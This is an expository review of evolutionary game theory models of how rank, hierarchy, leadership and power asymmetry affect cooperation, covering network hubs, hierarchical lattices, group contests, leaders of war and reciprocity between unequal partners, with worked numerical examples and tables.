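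Adding up payoffs favours cooperating hubs less when they lose payoff to neighbours who defect. They lose nothing to defectors in the simplified prisoner's dilemma, but in the donation game a cooperator bears a cost c for every neighbour and receives b only from those who cooperate. A hub with 100 neighbours, 60 of whom cooperate, earns 80 if b = 3 and c = 1. If b falls to 1.5, she loses 10 and few would want to copy her. In public goods games on scale-free networks, hubs help cooperation if every cooperator contributes the same total however many groups she belongs to, so that a hub's cost doesn't grow with her number of groups.

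More recent work finds that hubs can hinder cooperation. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, study averaged payoffs under weak selection, where players copy only their neighbours. The standard result under these rules is that, at the same average degree, cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio on a network with hubs than on one where everyone has the same degree.

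They show that one can reverse this by changing the strength of the ties, which sets how often two players interact and how readily they copy each other. They make a tie's strength inversely proportional to the product of the two players' numbers of neighbours, so a tie between two players with two neighbours each is 2,500 times as strong as a tie between two hubs with 100 each. Networks with hubs then supported cooperation better than networks without them, and the scheme also worked widely across 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones. Whether a large audience helps or hurts cooperation therefore depends on whether players compare total or average payoffs, how much payoff a hub gives up by cooperating, and how much of her interaction is with other hubs.

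### Chiefs and staff

In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on hierarchical lattices*, Vukov and Szabó (2005) stacked square lattices to form a structure that looks more like an organisation chart than a scale-free network does. Each player has four colleagues on her own level, four staff below her and one chief above her, except that players at the top have no chief and those at the bottom have no staff. Each level has a quarter as many players as the one below it, so about three quarters of the population is at the bottom. Rank is purely a matter of position, because chiefs have no special influence over copying and players compare average payoffs.

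With one level, cooperators survived only up to T ≈ 1.03. This limit rose as Vukov and Szabó added levels, but seemed to be flattening out by the sixth. However, the overall share of cooperators and the average income were both highest with four levels at almost every value of T.

Cooperation was always least common on the bottom level. With two, three or four levels, it increased steadily towards the top. With five levels, the second level from the top was the most cooperative over a wide range of T, and the top level overtook it only when cooperators were close to dying out. With six levels, the most cooperative level could be the first, second or third from the top, depending on T. Defectors on the top two levels then earned more than defectors elsewhere, because they could exploit the many cooperators below them.

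It is hard to tell how much of this is due to hierarchy. Adding a second level also raises the average number of neighbours from 4 to 5.6 and creates triangles of mutual neighbours, which a square lattice lacks. Vukov and Szabó mention both as possible reasons why cooperators survived greater temptation. Comparing the two-level network with an unlayered one that has the same degrees and as many triangles would help separate these effects.

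They also tried a hierarchical network without the lattice links between colleagues. It consists of groups of five nested inside larger and larger modules, with the outer members of each module linked to a central player. Cooperators died out at every level of temptation. Some small groups of cooperators survived for a long time, but once a single defector got in, defection soon spread through the whole group. Links to a common superior were evidently not enough to sustain cooperation.

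### Help that flows one way

In all these networks, linked players can help each other. But in an organisation, a senior engineer may often help a trainee who cannot help her. *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions* (Su and Plotkin, 2021) studies a donation game in which some links are one-way, so that only one of the two players can give. Selection is weak, and a randomly chosen player copies someone she has a link to, preferring those who earn more. In one version, players copy those who can give to them, and in the other, they copy those they can give to.

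One-way links have only a small effect on cooperation, even though a cooperator may pass on her strategy to someone who can never repay her. In a large population with only two-way links, cooperation needs the usual b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours. If all links are one-way, half of them incoming and half outgoing, cooperation needs b/c > k − 1 when receivers copy givers, and b/c > k(k − 1)/(k − 2) when givers copy receivers. For k = 10, the three thresholds are 10, 9 and 11.25.

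A mixture works best. If a share p of the links is one-way and k is large, both versions have the same condition:

b/c > k(2 − p)²/(4 − 3p)

The right-hand side is smallest at p = 2/3, where it is 8k/9. To see why, suppose that each player has 12 links and that receivers copy givers. Cooperators tend to have more cooperative neighbours than defectors do, because neighbours copy one another. Su and Plotkin show that this difference is twice as large for a two-way neighbour as for a one-way giver, and that it grows as more links become one-way. For 12 links, their formulas give approximately:

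| | All links two-way | Two thirds one-way | All links one-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| People a cooperator pays to help | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Extra benefit she receives, compared with a defector | b | 0.75b | 0.5b |
| b/c needed | 12 | 10.7 | 12 |

When the first links become one-way, a cooperator saves more than she loses. Once more than two thirds of the links are one-way, she loses too many of the two-way neighbours who are most likely to reciprocate.

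In this comparison, the number of links stays fixed, but the number of people each player helps falls from 12 to 8. On a two-way network where everyone has eight neighbours, cooperation needs only b/c > 8. By the same formula, one-way links always make cooperation harder if the number of people each player helps stays the same. One-way links are therefore useful mainly where people cannot drop some of their contacts.

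The result also does not cover a strict chain of command, because Su and Plotkin assume that a strategy can spread from any player to any other. If help flows only downwards and people copy only those who help them, the person at the top has nobody to copy, and everyone below eventually adopts that person's strategy, whether or not it is beneficial. Selection works only if the network has loops. When receivers copy givers, cooperation does best in networks with many triangles in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, so that help can come back in two steps. When givers copy receivers, cooperation does best if many people give to the same few, which resembles a hierarchy with hubs at the top.

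Su and Plotkin calculated the minimum b/c that cooperation needs in four real networks, where between 45% and 80% of the links are one-way. In each network, this threshold was lower than if all links had been two-way. The difference was tiny among Costa Rican families when receivers copied givers (3.88 instead of 3.95) but large among Twitter users when givers copied receivers (3.06 instead of 8.83). However, the networks record visits, friendship, trust and following, which don't clearly show who helps whom. For example, a physician who asks a colleague for advice counts as the giver, although the colleague gives the advice.

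### Leaders whom followers copy

Prestige can also give one person influence over a whole group. Anthropologists describe Melanesian "Big Men" who attract followers through skill and generosity, and whose core following rarely exceeds 80 people. In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) ask whether such leaders can spread cooperation without punishing anyone or meeting the same followers again.

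In one model, people learn in childhood either to cooperate or to defect, usually from those who did well. They later join random groups of n people to play a public goods game, in which each contribution costs c and produces a benefit b that the group shares equally. The leader moves first. Followers then each copy the leader with probability p, and otherwise do what they learned as children.

A cooperative leader earns back part of her cost through the people who copy her. In a group of five with b = 3 and c = 1, a contributor loses 0.4 on her own contribution. If p is one half, two of the four followers copy the leader on average. Their contributions bring her 1.2, so she is 0.8 better off than if she had openly defected. In general, a leader gains by cooperating if:

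b/n + p(n − 1)b/n > c

In a large group this becomes pb > c.

Followers have no such incentive because nobody copies them. Cooperation can spread among them only if copying makes members of the same group sufficiently alike. In a large group, the probability that two followers have both copied the leader is p², which plays the same role as the assortment q among equals, so cooperation spreads if p²b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires followers to copy their leader more than 58% of the time, whereas a leader gains by cooperating if they copy her more than a third of the time.

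The condition assumes that followers keep what they copied and pass it on. If they keep it only with probability s, then p² becomes sp². With p = 0.7 and s = 0.5, the benefit has to be about four times the cost. If s is zero, cooperation never spreads in a large group. Henrich and colleagues conclude that followers who merely go along out of deference or fear contribute little to the evolution of cooperation, so in this model prestige can help cooperation spread but dominance cannot.

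Henrich and colleagues find that once cooperation is common, selection would not favour followers who stop copying their leader, because these followers learned to cooperate as children anyway and gain nothing by ignoring the leader. Selection might still favour them where many people defect, because there a follower could often get a higher payoff by ignoring a cooperative leader.

A more serious problem is a leader who hides her defection, because the model assumes that followers see what she does. If the leader in the group of five could withhold her contribution but appear to have made it, two followers would still contribute and she would gain 1.2 instead of 0.8. A leader who hides her defection always gains c − b/n more than she would by cooperating honestly, however much prestige she has.

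Suppose, then, that followers find out in time with probability u and copy her defection instead. Honest cooperation pays better if:

u × p(n − 1)b/n > c − b/n

The value of u must be above one third in the group of five and above two thirds in a very large group with the same p, b and c, although followers in the large group are probably less able to observe the leader directly. People tend to learn more from those whose actions show that they mean what they say, which might make deception harder. Henrich and colleagues leave this tendency for future work.

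### When differences between positions average out

It sometimes makes no difference which positions have an advantage. In *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) let payoffs depend on where players are in a network. They show that under certain conditions the population evolves approximately as if everyone played the same symmetric game, with payoffs averaged over all pairs of neighbours.

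In the donation game, only the average benefit and the average cost then matter. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and cooperating costs 1. A tenth of the players hold positions that let them give 32, and the rest can give only 2. The average benefit is 5, so cooperation spreads exactly as it would if everyone gave 5. It makes no difference whether the powerful players are next to one another or far apart. Under the update rule behind the condition b/c > k, cooperation spreads because b/c is 5 and k is 4.

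The result covers four common update rules, but it requires weak selection and a large network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, at least three. In McAvoy and Hauert's simulations of a snowdrift game, the prediction was already slightly off at a selection strength of 0.1 and clearly failed at 0.5. One of the four rules is the Fermi rule, where selection strength is 1/K, so the K of 0.1 that Perc and Szolnoki used corresponds to a strength of 10.

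This helps explain their finding that unequal stakes promote cooperation. Averaging the stakes multiplies all payoffs by the same number and leaves T unchanged, so inequality should have made almost no difference under weak selection. The gains in cooperation they found probably depend on strong selection. The averaging result does not apply directly to the lattice model of Liang and colleagues, where rank affects copying rather than payoffs.

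Rank must also belong to positions, or to players who keep it when they change strategy. If children inherit both rank and strategy from a parent, high-ranked cooperators can replace low-ranked ones, and a single average no longer describes the population.

Even when all the conditions hold, the arrangement of players can matter in some games. McAvoy and Hauert give the example of a snowdrift game in which cooperators who find shovelling harder do less of the work. Each player's payoff then depends on both players' costs together, so it matters who is next to whom. Two arrangements of the same players gave average payoffs for mutual cooperation of 3.07 and 2.96.

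The averaging result does not cover networks with hubs, because their players have different numbers of neighbours. *Structural symmetry in evolutionary games* (2015) describes a more general condition for weak selection on finite networks, in which each pair of positions has its own coefficients. The ability to give 32 could therefore affect cooperation differently if a hub had it than if a player with two neighbours did.

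## Rank as a larger share of what the group wins

High-ranked spotted hyenas can drive other clan members away from a kill, so they eat more of what the clan catches and gain more when it wins hunting grounds from its neighbours. They may therefore benefit from doing much of the fighting themselves, even if the rest of the clan hangs back. Gavrilets and Fortunato (2014), in *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict*, study a model in which this happens. Rank in this model only gives its holder a larger share of whatever the group wins and, unlike on the lattices, does not affect who copies whom.

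### A contest between groups

Many groups of n members compete for resources. Member i of group j makes an effort xij, which can be zero or any positive amount, and the group's total effort Xj is the sum of its members' efforts. The group's success is its share of the effort that all groups make:

Pj = Xj/ΣXk

A group that makes twice as much effort as another is therefore twice as successful. Members then divide the winnings by rank. The member of rank i gets a fixed share vi, and the shares in a group add up to 1. Each unit of effort costs c, whoever makes it. A member's fertility, which determines how many offspring it has compared with the rest of its group, is:

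fij = 1 + BPjvi − cxij

B is the total value of the resources, and G is the number of groups. The prize per head, p = B/(nG), is easier to work with. It is the expected benefit per member when all individuals are identical. If all groups make the same effort, a member's fertility is 1 + npvi − cxi.

Success also determines which groups survive. Every group in the next generation descends from a group in the current one, and a group's chance of becoming the parent is Pj. An individual's fitness is therefore:

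wij = Pj × fij/(average fertility in group j)

An individual benefits when its effort makes its group more successful, but that effort also lowers its fertility relative to its groupmates'. Members receive their ranks at random each generation, and their genes determine how much effort they make at each rank. No member can force another to contribute.

In the egalitarian baseline, where every share is 1/n, the total effort of a group evolves to (1 + p)/c. With p = 1 and c = 1 this is 2, so each member of a pair makes an effort of 1 and each member of a group of eight makes an effort of 0.25. Members of larger groups free ride more, but the group's total effort stays the same if the prize per head is unchanged. Even if p is zero, groups make some effort because they need it to survive.

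### Who contributes

When shares are unequal, all ranks contribute only if every share is larger than:

1/n − (1 + p)/(np[(n − 1)p + 2n − 1])

A group member whose share is below the threshold contributes nothing. For a pair with p = 1, the threshold is 1/2 − 2/8, or 0.25. Both members contribute if the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, but the lower-ranked one free rides if the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. In large groups the threshold is close to 1/n, so nearly everyone with a below-average share free rides.

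Suppose p is 1 and a group has eight members whose shares fall linearly, from 8/36 for rank 1 to 1/36 for rank 8. The threshold is about 0.114. Rank 5's share of 0.111 is just below it, so ranks 5 to 8 free ride.

It does not follow that ranks 1 to 4 all contribute. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the threshold rises when members drop out. Gavrilets and Fortunato therefore remove the free riders, recalculate the total effort, check the remaining shares against the new threshold, and repeat until nobody else drops out. With four contributors the threshold is 0.151, which is more than rank 4's share of 0.139. With three it is 0.155, and rank 3's share of 0.167 is large enough. These are the resulting efforts and fertilities for c = 1, calculated from their formulas:

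| Rank | Share of winnings | Effort | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.86 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.26 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.056 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Any member, equal shares | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

Surprisingly, three contributors make a greater total effort (2.57) than eight equals do (2), and rank 1 has lower fertility than everyone except rank 8, despite taking the largest share.

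The pair helps explain the higher total. As long as both members contribute, shifting a little of the winnings from one to the other leaves total effort at 2, because one adds exactly as much effort as the other withdraws. At shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the lower-ranked member's effort reaches zero and cannot fall further. Raising the top share beyond 0.75 therefore increases the total, which reaches 2.59 when the top member takes everything.

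High-ranked members have low fertility because they lose less from each extra unit of effort and so contribute more. Extra effort helps the group survive, which benefits all members equally. It also wins more resources, and a high-ranked member gets a larger share of these, which offsets more of the fertility it loses through effort. Each contributor adds effort until the net loss from another unit, as a proportion of its own fertility, equals the benefit from group survival. Because a high-ranked member's net loss is smaller, it reaches this point at a lower fertility. In the table, an extra 0.01 of the winnings adds 0.08 to a contributor's fertility, but the contributor spends about 0.21 more on effort.

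### Why this is not altruism

The top-ranked individual does better by contributing, though it looks like an altruist because its effort helps win a victory that benefits free riders more. If rank 1 in one group of eight contributed nothing while everyone else's contributions stayed the same, its fertility would rise from 79% to 137% of its group's average. But its group would be only 43% as successful as the others, so its fitness would fall from 0.79 to 0.60.

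Gavrilets and Fortunato describe high-ranked individuals as competing with their counterparts in other groups, not with their groupmates. An individual at the top would be better off at rank 4, but it can't choose its rank in this model. They add that high-ranked animals may not be worse off overall, because they can also take resources from their groupmates that are unrelated to the contest between groups. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction about fertility hard to test, because a successful leader would refute the model only if one could separate its gains from the two sources.

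Hierarchy increases cooperation within groups, but average fertility in the example is lower than among equals (1.68 compared with 1.75). The groups compete for a fixed amount, so if they all try harder, each still wins as much as before, and the extra effort is wasted for the population as a whole.

A hierarchical group could still have an advantage over an egalitarian one. At the efforts in the example, it would be 28% more successful. Gavrilets and Fortunato think hierarchical groups would probably outcompete egalitarian ones for this reason. However, their model gives all groups the same division of winnings. In a mixed population, both kinds of group would face different opponents, so their efforts would probably evolve to different levels.

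### Simulations and evidence from animals

The formulas assume that groups form at random, so groupmates are no more closely related than strangers. To relax this assumption, Gavrilets and Fortunato simulated 1,000 groups over 200,000 generations. Each group had n males and n females, where n was 4, 8 or 12. Only males contributed, and only they shared the winnings. Sons stayed in their group and daughters left, as in chimpanzees, so the males in a group were somewhat related.

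In the model, each member's share of the prize is proportional to (n + 1 − i)^s, where n is the group size, i is the member's rank and s is the steepness of the hierarchy. Shares are equal at s = 0 and fall linearly with rank at s = 1. The simulations used five values of s from 0.25 to 4. In groups of eight with s = 2, only the top three ranks contributed substantially. Total effort rose with both steepness and the prize per head, while the top ranks' share of reproduction fell as the hierarchy became steeper.

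Relatedness raised individual and total effort and led more low-ranked members to contribute, but the effect was not large. With equal shares, the formula gives an increase of about 30% for this pattern of dispersal.

The main results also held when the strongest groups won a disproportionate amount, and when members shared equally but differed in how much the same effort reduced their fitness. In the second case, the members who lost the least fitness per unit of effort did most of the work and could have the fewest offspring. The same mathematics describes members who differ in fighting strength, so a strong animal may contribute most even if it gets no extra food.

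This pattern of effort appears in several species. High-ranked male chimpanzees travel further into the periphery of their territory on border patrols, and high-ranked female blue monkeys and ring-tailed lemurs take part in territorial defence more than low-ranked females do. There is less evidence on reproduction. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, the most aggressive warriors had lower reproductive success than other men, but they may not have been the men with the largest shares.

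Even if high-ranked animals do more, they may not fully make up for how little the others do. The review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that neighbouring groups' ranges overlap more in primate species with larger groups, which suggests that large groups are worse at defending territory. In the model, this can happen only if the prize per head falls as groups grow.

Gavrilets and Fortunato also offer their result as an evolutionary basis for equity theory, the psychological theory that workers want the ratio of reward to effort to be the same for everyone. Contributors' efforts in the model do increase linearly with their shares, but not in proportion to them. In the table, rank 1 gets a third more than rank 3 but makes more than five times the effort, so its ratio of reward to effort is much lower.

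### When effort gets harder the more one does

In the basic model, every unit of effort costs the same, though effort probably becomes more costly as a fighter tires. Suppose instead that the cost of effort x is proportional to x^k, and that members add effort until the extra cost equals their share of the group's extra gain. If each unit of effort adds the same amount to the group's gain, a member with share v exerts effort proportional to v^(1/(k − 1)).

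With k = 2, effort is proportional to the share, so total effort is the same however a group divides its winnings. With k = 1.5, changing equal shares to 0.9 and 0.1 increases a pair's total effort by 64%. With k = 3, the same change lowers it by 11%, because additional effort becomes so burdensome that the leader adds less than the other member withdraws.

Gavrilets reached a similar conclusion in a wider review of models, *Collective action problem in heterogeneous groups* (2015). Inequality typically raises group effort when costs and benefits are weakly nonlinear and lowers it when they are strongly nonlinear. The effect of group size also reverses between these two cases. In both, the members with the most at stake, the lowest costs or the greatest abilities usually contribute most.

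Economists have found that the number of members who contribute also depends on how costs rise with effort. According to *Optimal prize allocations in group contests*, Baik found that only the most skilled member of each group contributes if costs are linear, and Ryvkin found that everyone contributes if each unit of effort costs more than the last. Costs are linear in Gavrilets and Fortunato's model, but several members often contribute. This is probably because a member's fitness in the model depends on its fertility relative to its groupmates, so another unit of effort lowers its fitness more if its fertility is already low.

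The model also lets one member replace several others, since only the sum of their efforts counts. If guards must each hold a different part of a wall, the group is only as strong as its weakest part. The member with the smallest share then determines the outcome, and equal shares are best. A physical limit on effort has a milder effect. Gavrilets and Fortunato expect more members to contribute if the top rank can't do all the work it otherwise would.

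### Leaders who start fights

A high-ranked individual may also decide whether the group fights. *Leaders of war*, by Sankey, Hunt and colleagues, combines this power with unequal rewards. They simulated 200 groups that each began with one leader and 19 followers. One gene sets how likely an individual is to be aggressive when it leads. Two others set how hard it fights, between 0 and 1, as a leader and as a follower.

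When two groups meet and only one leader is aggressive, that leader's group takes the whole resource, worth six births, without a fight. If both leaders are peaceful, the groups split it. If both are aggressive, the groups fight, and the one with the greater total effort wins. By default, the losing group suffers six deaths and the winning group 0.9 on average. Members who fight harder are more likely to die, but they are no more likely to reproduce afterwards. Leaders are, by default, twice as likely to reproduce as followers.

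Depending on the conditions, one of three outcomes evolved: "heroic" leaders fought hard while their followers held back, "exploitative" leaders held back and left the fighting to their followers, or everyone fought hard. Selection favoured heroic leaders when groups were large, migration was frequent, fighting greatly reduced a fighter's payoff, and groups rarely encountered each other.

A leader's effort depends largely on whether it can change the result. If 19 followers each make an effort of 0.9, a leader can add at most 6% to the total, compared with 53% if they each make an effort of 0.1. Leaders therefore tend to make up for reluctant followers, as in Gavrilets and Fortunato's model, but leave the fighting to followers who are willing.

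The effect of unequal rewards is the opposite of what Gavrilets and Fortunato found. Leaders fought less than their followers when they had a larger share of reproduction, and more when they had a smaller share. Sankey and colleagues point out that a leader with many offspring to come has more to lose by dying. Its offspring also make up more of the group, and the leader benefits if they fight hard as followers.

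The limit on effort probably contributes to the difference between the models. In *Leaders of war*, a leader can never do more than one follower who fights as hard as possible, however much it stands to gain. Fighting can also kill a leader and end its tenure, whereas effort in the earlier model only reduces fertility. A larger share therefore makes leaders contribute more only if they can also affect the outcome without risking the position that gives them their share.

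Across 150 simulations with different costs of fighting, leaders were more aggressive when followers fought harder, with a correlation of 0.999. Costly fights discourage both leaders and followers, so Sankey and colleagues also held the costs constant and changed other conditions that make followers fight harder, such as how often groups meet. Leaders still became more aggressive, which rules out the cost of fighting as the only explanation. But these other conditions may also affect leaders directly.

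In an earlier model by Johnstone and colleagues, all followers had to fight. Leaders who received a large reward or ran a small risk then started fights that left their cooperating followers worse off. In banded mongooses, for example, dominant females seem to lead males into dangerous encounters in order to mate with males from other groups.

Evidence from human armies depends on which leaders one looks at. Gavrilets and Fortunato note that lieutenants, who usually lead combat patrols, had the highest mortality in the US Army in Iraq. Sankey and colleagues cite the same study as part of their evidence that the risk of injury falls with military rank. Both could be right, since lieutenants lead small groups in the field but are the lowest-ranked commissioned officers, and the people who decide whether to go to war are much further from the fighting.

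### Hunting in a hierarchy

In both contest models, members who do nothing still share in a victory. *The effects of social rank and payoff structure* (Jarvey, Aminpour and Bohm, 2022) instead studies group hunts in which only the hunters eat. Its simulation has 3,600 agents on a 60-by-60 grid. All the agents are ranked in one strict order, and offspring rank just below their parent, as among spotted hyenas. Agents play in groups of five neighbours, and each decides whether to hunt small prey alone or join a group hunt for large prey. Five genes set an agent's probability of joining at each relative rank in the group.

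Hunting alone yields 5 points when it succeeds, and a successful group hunt yields an average of either 10 or 6 points per hunter. Both kinds of hunt succeed half the time, but an agent who tries to catch large prey alone succeeds only 5% of the time. Hunters divide the payoff according to tolerance, the fraction of a hunter's payoff that the next-ranked hunter gets. They share equally at a tolerance of 1. At the lowest tolerance, 0.64, each hunter gets 64% as much as the hunter ranked just above.

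If all five agents join a successful hunt, the rules give these payoffs:

| Rank among hunters | Average 10, tolerance 1 | Average 10, tolerance 0.64 | Average 6, tolerance 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20.17 | 12.10 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.91 | 7.74 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.26 | 4.96 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.29 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.38 | 2.03 |

With equal sharing, agents evolved to hunt together nearly 100% of the time at both payoffs. As tolerance fell, they hunted together less, so hierarchy reduced cooperation.

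Suppose each agent in a group of five leaves if it would get more by hunting alone, which yields 5. With an average payoff of 10 per member and a tolerance of 0.64, the lowest-ranked hunter gets 3.38 and leaves. The fourth is then the lowest, gets 4.54 and leaves too. The remaining three stay, since the third gets 6. With an average of 6, the group falls apart completely, because even in a hunt with two members the lower-ranked one gets only 4.68.

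When sharing was unequal, the top-ranked simulated agent in a group generally joined hunts more often than the others, but ranks 2 to 5 differed little. With the larger payoff, the gap between the top rank and the rest was widest at the lowest tolerance. With the smaller payoff, it was widest at moderate tolerance, and agents still hunted in groups occasionally even under the most unequal sharing.

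Jarvey and colleagues suggest that a low-ranked agent may do well by joining when higher-ranked agents stay away. Kinship might also help, because offspring live within two cells of their parent, but the researchers did not test this. Competition between neighbours could explain why even agents of rank 2 were often reluctant to join. The top hunter gets 14.64 points in a group of three and 20.17 in a group of five, so agents that join help a superior whose offspring may take their place on the grid.

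Unequal shares had the opposite effect in Gavrilets and Fortunato's model because a leader there could work harder when others withdrew. In the hunting simulation, an agent can only join or not, so a larger share can't make the top-ranked hunter work harder to make up for any who leave because their shares are smaller.

### Fixed shares, coercion and competition

Some groups adjust their shares to recruit fighters. *Intergroup conflict*, a review of fighting between groups in humans and other animals, describes research by Mathew on the Turkana of East Africa, who promise reluctant members an attractive share of the spoils. Early eighteenth-century pirates, whom Gavrilets and Fortunato cite as an effective fighting group, divided their spoils fairly evenly, with the captain getting only twice as much as an ordinary crew member. If a group can adjust shares to bring in more fighters, a large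 share for the leader may be unnecessary.

Leaders might even want smaller shares. In a population of pairs with p = 1 and c = 1, the top member's fertility is 0.5 if its share is 0.75, but 1 if everyone shares equally. A single leader who gave up part of its share would not gain this much, because leaders in other groups would still make large efforts. *Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests* (2013) reports a similar result in economics. If a contest is "hard" enough for a group, giving one member the entire private stake maximises the group's chance of winning, but many members would be better off with smaller stakes. If members can also use effort to take shares from one another, the pattern can reverse, so that low-ranking members contribute while high-ranking members take.

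Inequality may help a group that cannot pressure or reward its contributors but hinder one that can. In *Selective Incentives and Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests*, Nitzan and Ueda model a group that encourages effort by sharing its members' costs. If all members value the prize equally, some cost-sharing rule leads them to contribute what is best for the group, but no rule based only on contributions can do this if their valuations differ.

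Coercion can also allow leaders to fight less. Among humans, leaders of larger groups contribute less, contrary to the prediction of Sankey and colleagues, who suggest punishment and persuasion as possible reasons. Soldiers in the First World War, for example, faced courts martial for cowardice. Gavrilets and Fortunato expect that high-ranked individuals could evolve to punish free riders, but leave open how these individuals would divide their effort between punishing and fighting.

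Competition between groups matters less for who contributes than one might expect. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* distinguishes contests between groups from "us vs. nature" problems, such as defence against predators, where a group's success does not depend on its neighbours. In "us vs. nature" problems, success rises with the group's total effort Z, as in the formula Z/(Z + Z0), where Z0 is the effort at which success reaches half its maximum.

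Suppose that two members can produce food worth at most 16, that Z0 and the cost of effort are both 1, and that each simply maximises its own payoff. Only the member with the larger share contributes:

| Top member's share | Total effort | Top member's payoff | Other member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.83 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| 0.55 | 1.97 | 3.87 | 4.77 |
| 0.75 | 2.46 | 6.07 | 2.85 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

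With equal shares, both members can contribute, and the payoffs in the table are for the case where they split the effort. A slightly larger share leaves the top member worse off than the free rider, even though there is no rival group. The extra effort also produces more food here, instead of cancelling out a neighbour's effort. The two members' combined payoff rises from 8.5 to 9, but at a share of 1 the top member gets all of it.

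People may not respond to unequal stakes in this way. In public goods experiments, Kolle (2015) found that voluntary contributions fell when group members valued the public good unequally, but rose when they differed in their ability to provide it. Both results held with and without opportunities to punish. Kolle's main explanation is that people's willingness to cooperate depends on how contributions affect the other members' payoffs. When a more capable member contributes, everyone gains more, but a contribution from a member with a larger stake mostly benefits that member.

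## Rank as power over a partner's reward in repeated games

In a bad year, a landowner can save a tenant's harvest by lending him a plough team. The tenant can offer her a day's work in return, but this helps her much less, even if the two favours are equally hard to give. Her choice to help therefore affects his income more than his choice affects hers. Having this kind of power is different from getting a larger share of what a group wins, because the powerful partner may gain less from the exchange than the weaker one. In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) study how such power affects reciprocity.

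### The partner who gains least decides

Two players repeat a donation game, meeting again after each round with probability w. Each either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c. It raises the partner's payoff by (1 + g)b if the helper is the more powerful player and by (1 − g)b if the helper is the weaker one. The power gap g ranges from 0, where the players are equal, towards 1. When both cooperate, they produce a total benefit of 2b per round whatever g is, so the gap changes only how that benefit is divided.

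The condition for stable reciprocity follows as it does among equals, except that the powerful partner receives (1 − g)b instead of b. If the weaker partner plays tit-for-tat, she does better by reciprocating if:

w > c/((1 − g)b)

For the weaker partner, the condition is w > c/((1 + g)b), which is easier to meet. When g is 0, both become the usual w > c/b. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the formulas give:

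| Power gap g | w the powerful partner needs | w the weaker partner needs | Her gain per round | His gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | none suffices | 0.25 | 0 | 1.20 |

From g = 0.6 upwards, no w is high enough to sustain mutual cooperation, because the powerful partner would gain nothing even if both cooperated forever. Above 0.6, the weaker partner also loses more by helping than the powerful partner gains. At g = 0.7, the loss is 0.4 and the gain is 0.3, so their combined payoff would be higher if the weaker partner stopped helping. The end of mutual cooperation in that range is therefore not much of a loss in itself.

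Reciprocity is stable only if both partners prefer it, so its stability depends on the partner who gains less, here the powerful one. If the powerful partner instead received (1 + g)b and the weaker partner received (1 − g)b, as when a patron takes more than she gives, the condition for stability would be the same, but the weaker partner would be the first to defect. The result comes from unequal gains from cooperation and holds whichever partner has the power.

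Even where reciprocity is stable, a power gap also makes it harder to establish. Colnaghi and colleagues first treat power as a fixed trait, with one replicator equation for powerful players and another for weaker ones. At w = 0.9 and the same b and c, reciprocity among equals gives a higher payoff than defection once 7% of partners reciprocate. At g = 0.5, by the same equations, weaker players do better by reciprocating once 4% of powerful players reciprocate, but powerful players do better by reciprocating only once 44% of weaker players do. A population in which everyone defects is stable at every g and w.

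### Strategies that depend on power

People are often powerful in one situation and weak in another. Colnaghi and colleagues therefore also study players who are equally likely to be strong or weak in any encounter. Half of their encounters are with equals, a quarter with stronger partners and a quarter with weaker ones. A player can use tit-for-tat or constant defection against each of these three kinds of partner, so there are eight possible strategies.

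In the prisoner's dilemma, four of the eight strategies can be evolutionarily stable in a very large population: reciprocating with everyone, with nobody, only with equals, or only with unequals. All four treat stronger and weaker partners alike. Suppose instead that everyone reciprocates with stronger partners but defects against weaker ones. In each unequal encounter, the weaker partner loses c in the first round and gets nothing back. A mutant that also defects against stronger partners avoids this loss, so it spreads.

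At g = 0.5 in the example, reciprocity is stable between equals once w exceeds 0.4, but between unequals only once w exceeds 0.8. Colnaghi and colleagues used a Moran process with rare mutations to test whether players who reciprocate only with equals do best between those values. Such players won only in a narrow range of w, and only in large populations of 500 or 1,000. Otherwise, players who always defected prevailed at low w, and players who reciprocated with everyone prevailed at high w.

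Colnaghi and colleagues conclude that the ability to read power is unlikely to be advantageous in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet this ability must be what makes the power gap, g, harmful when positions vary. If all players ignored power, g would have no effect, because everyone is strong as often as weak and the gains and losses cancel out. Two reciprocators would earn (b − c)/(1 − w) on average at any g. Only players who can tell when they are strong can defect just in the encounters where reciprocity gives them the lowest payoff. They can invade a population of reciprocators when g is large, and although they rarely become common, they probably help more general defection spread.

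Players benefit more often from responding to a partner's power in the snowdrift game. Here the whole job costs 2c, which the players share if both work. At g = 0.5, if both shovel, the powerful partner gains 0.1 and the weaker one 1.1. If only the weaker partner shovels, he gets 0.7, which is still better than staying stuck, and the powerful partner gets 0.5. At low and moderate w, the most successful strategy was to reciprocate with equal and stronger partners but defect against weaker ones. At high w, reciprocating with everyone did better. In a very large population, the best strategy changes at w = 0.8, the same threshold as before. Defecting gives the powerful partner 0.5 once, while reciprocating gives her 0.1 per round, which also totals 0.5 over the average of five rounds at w = 0.8.

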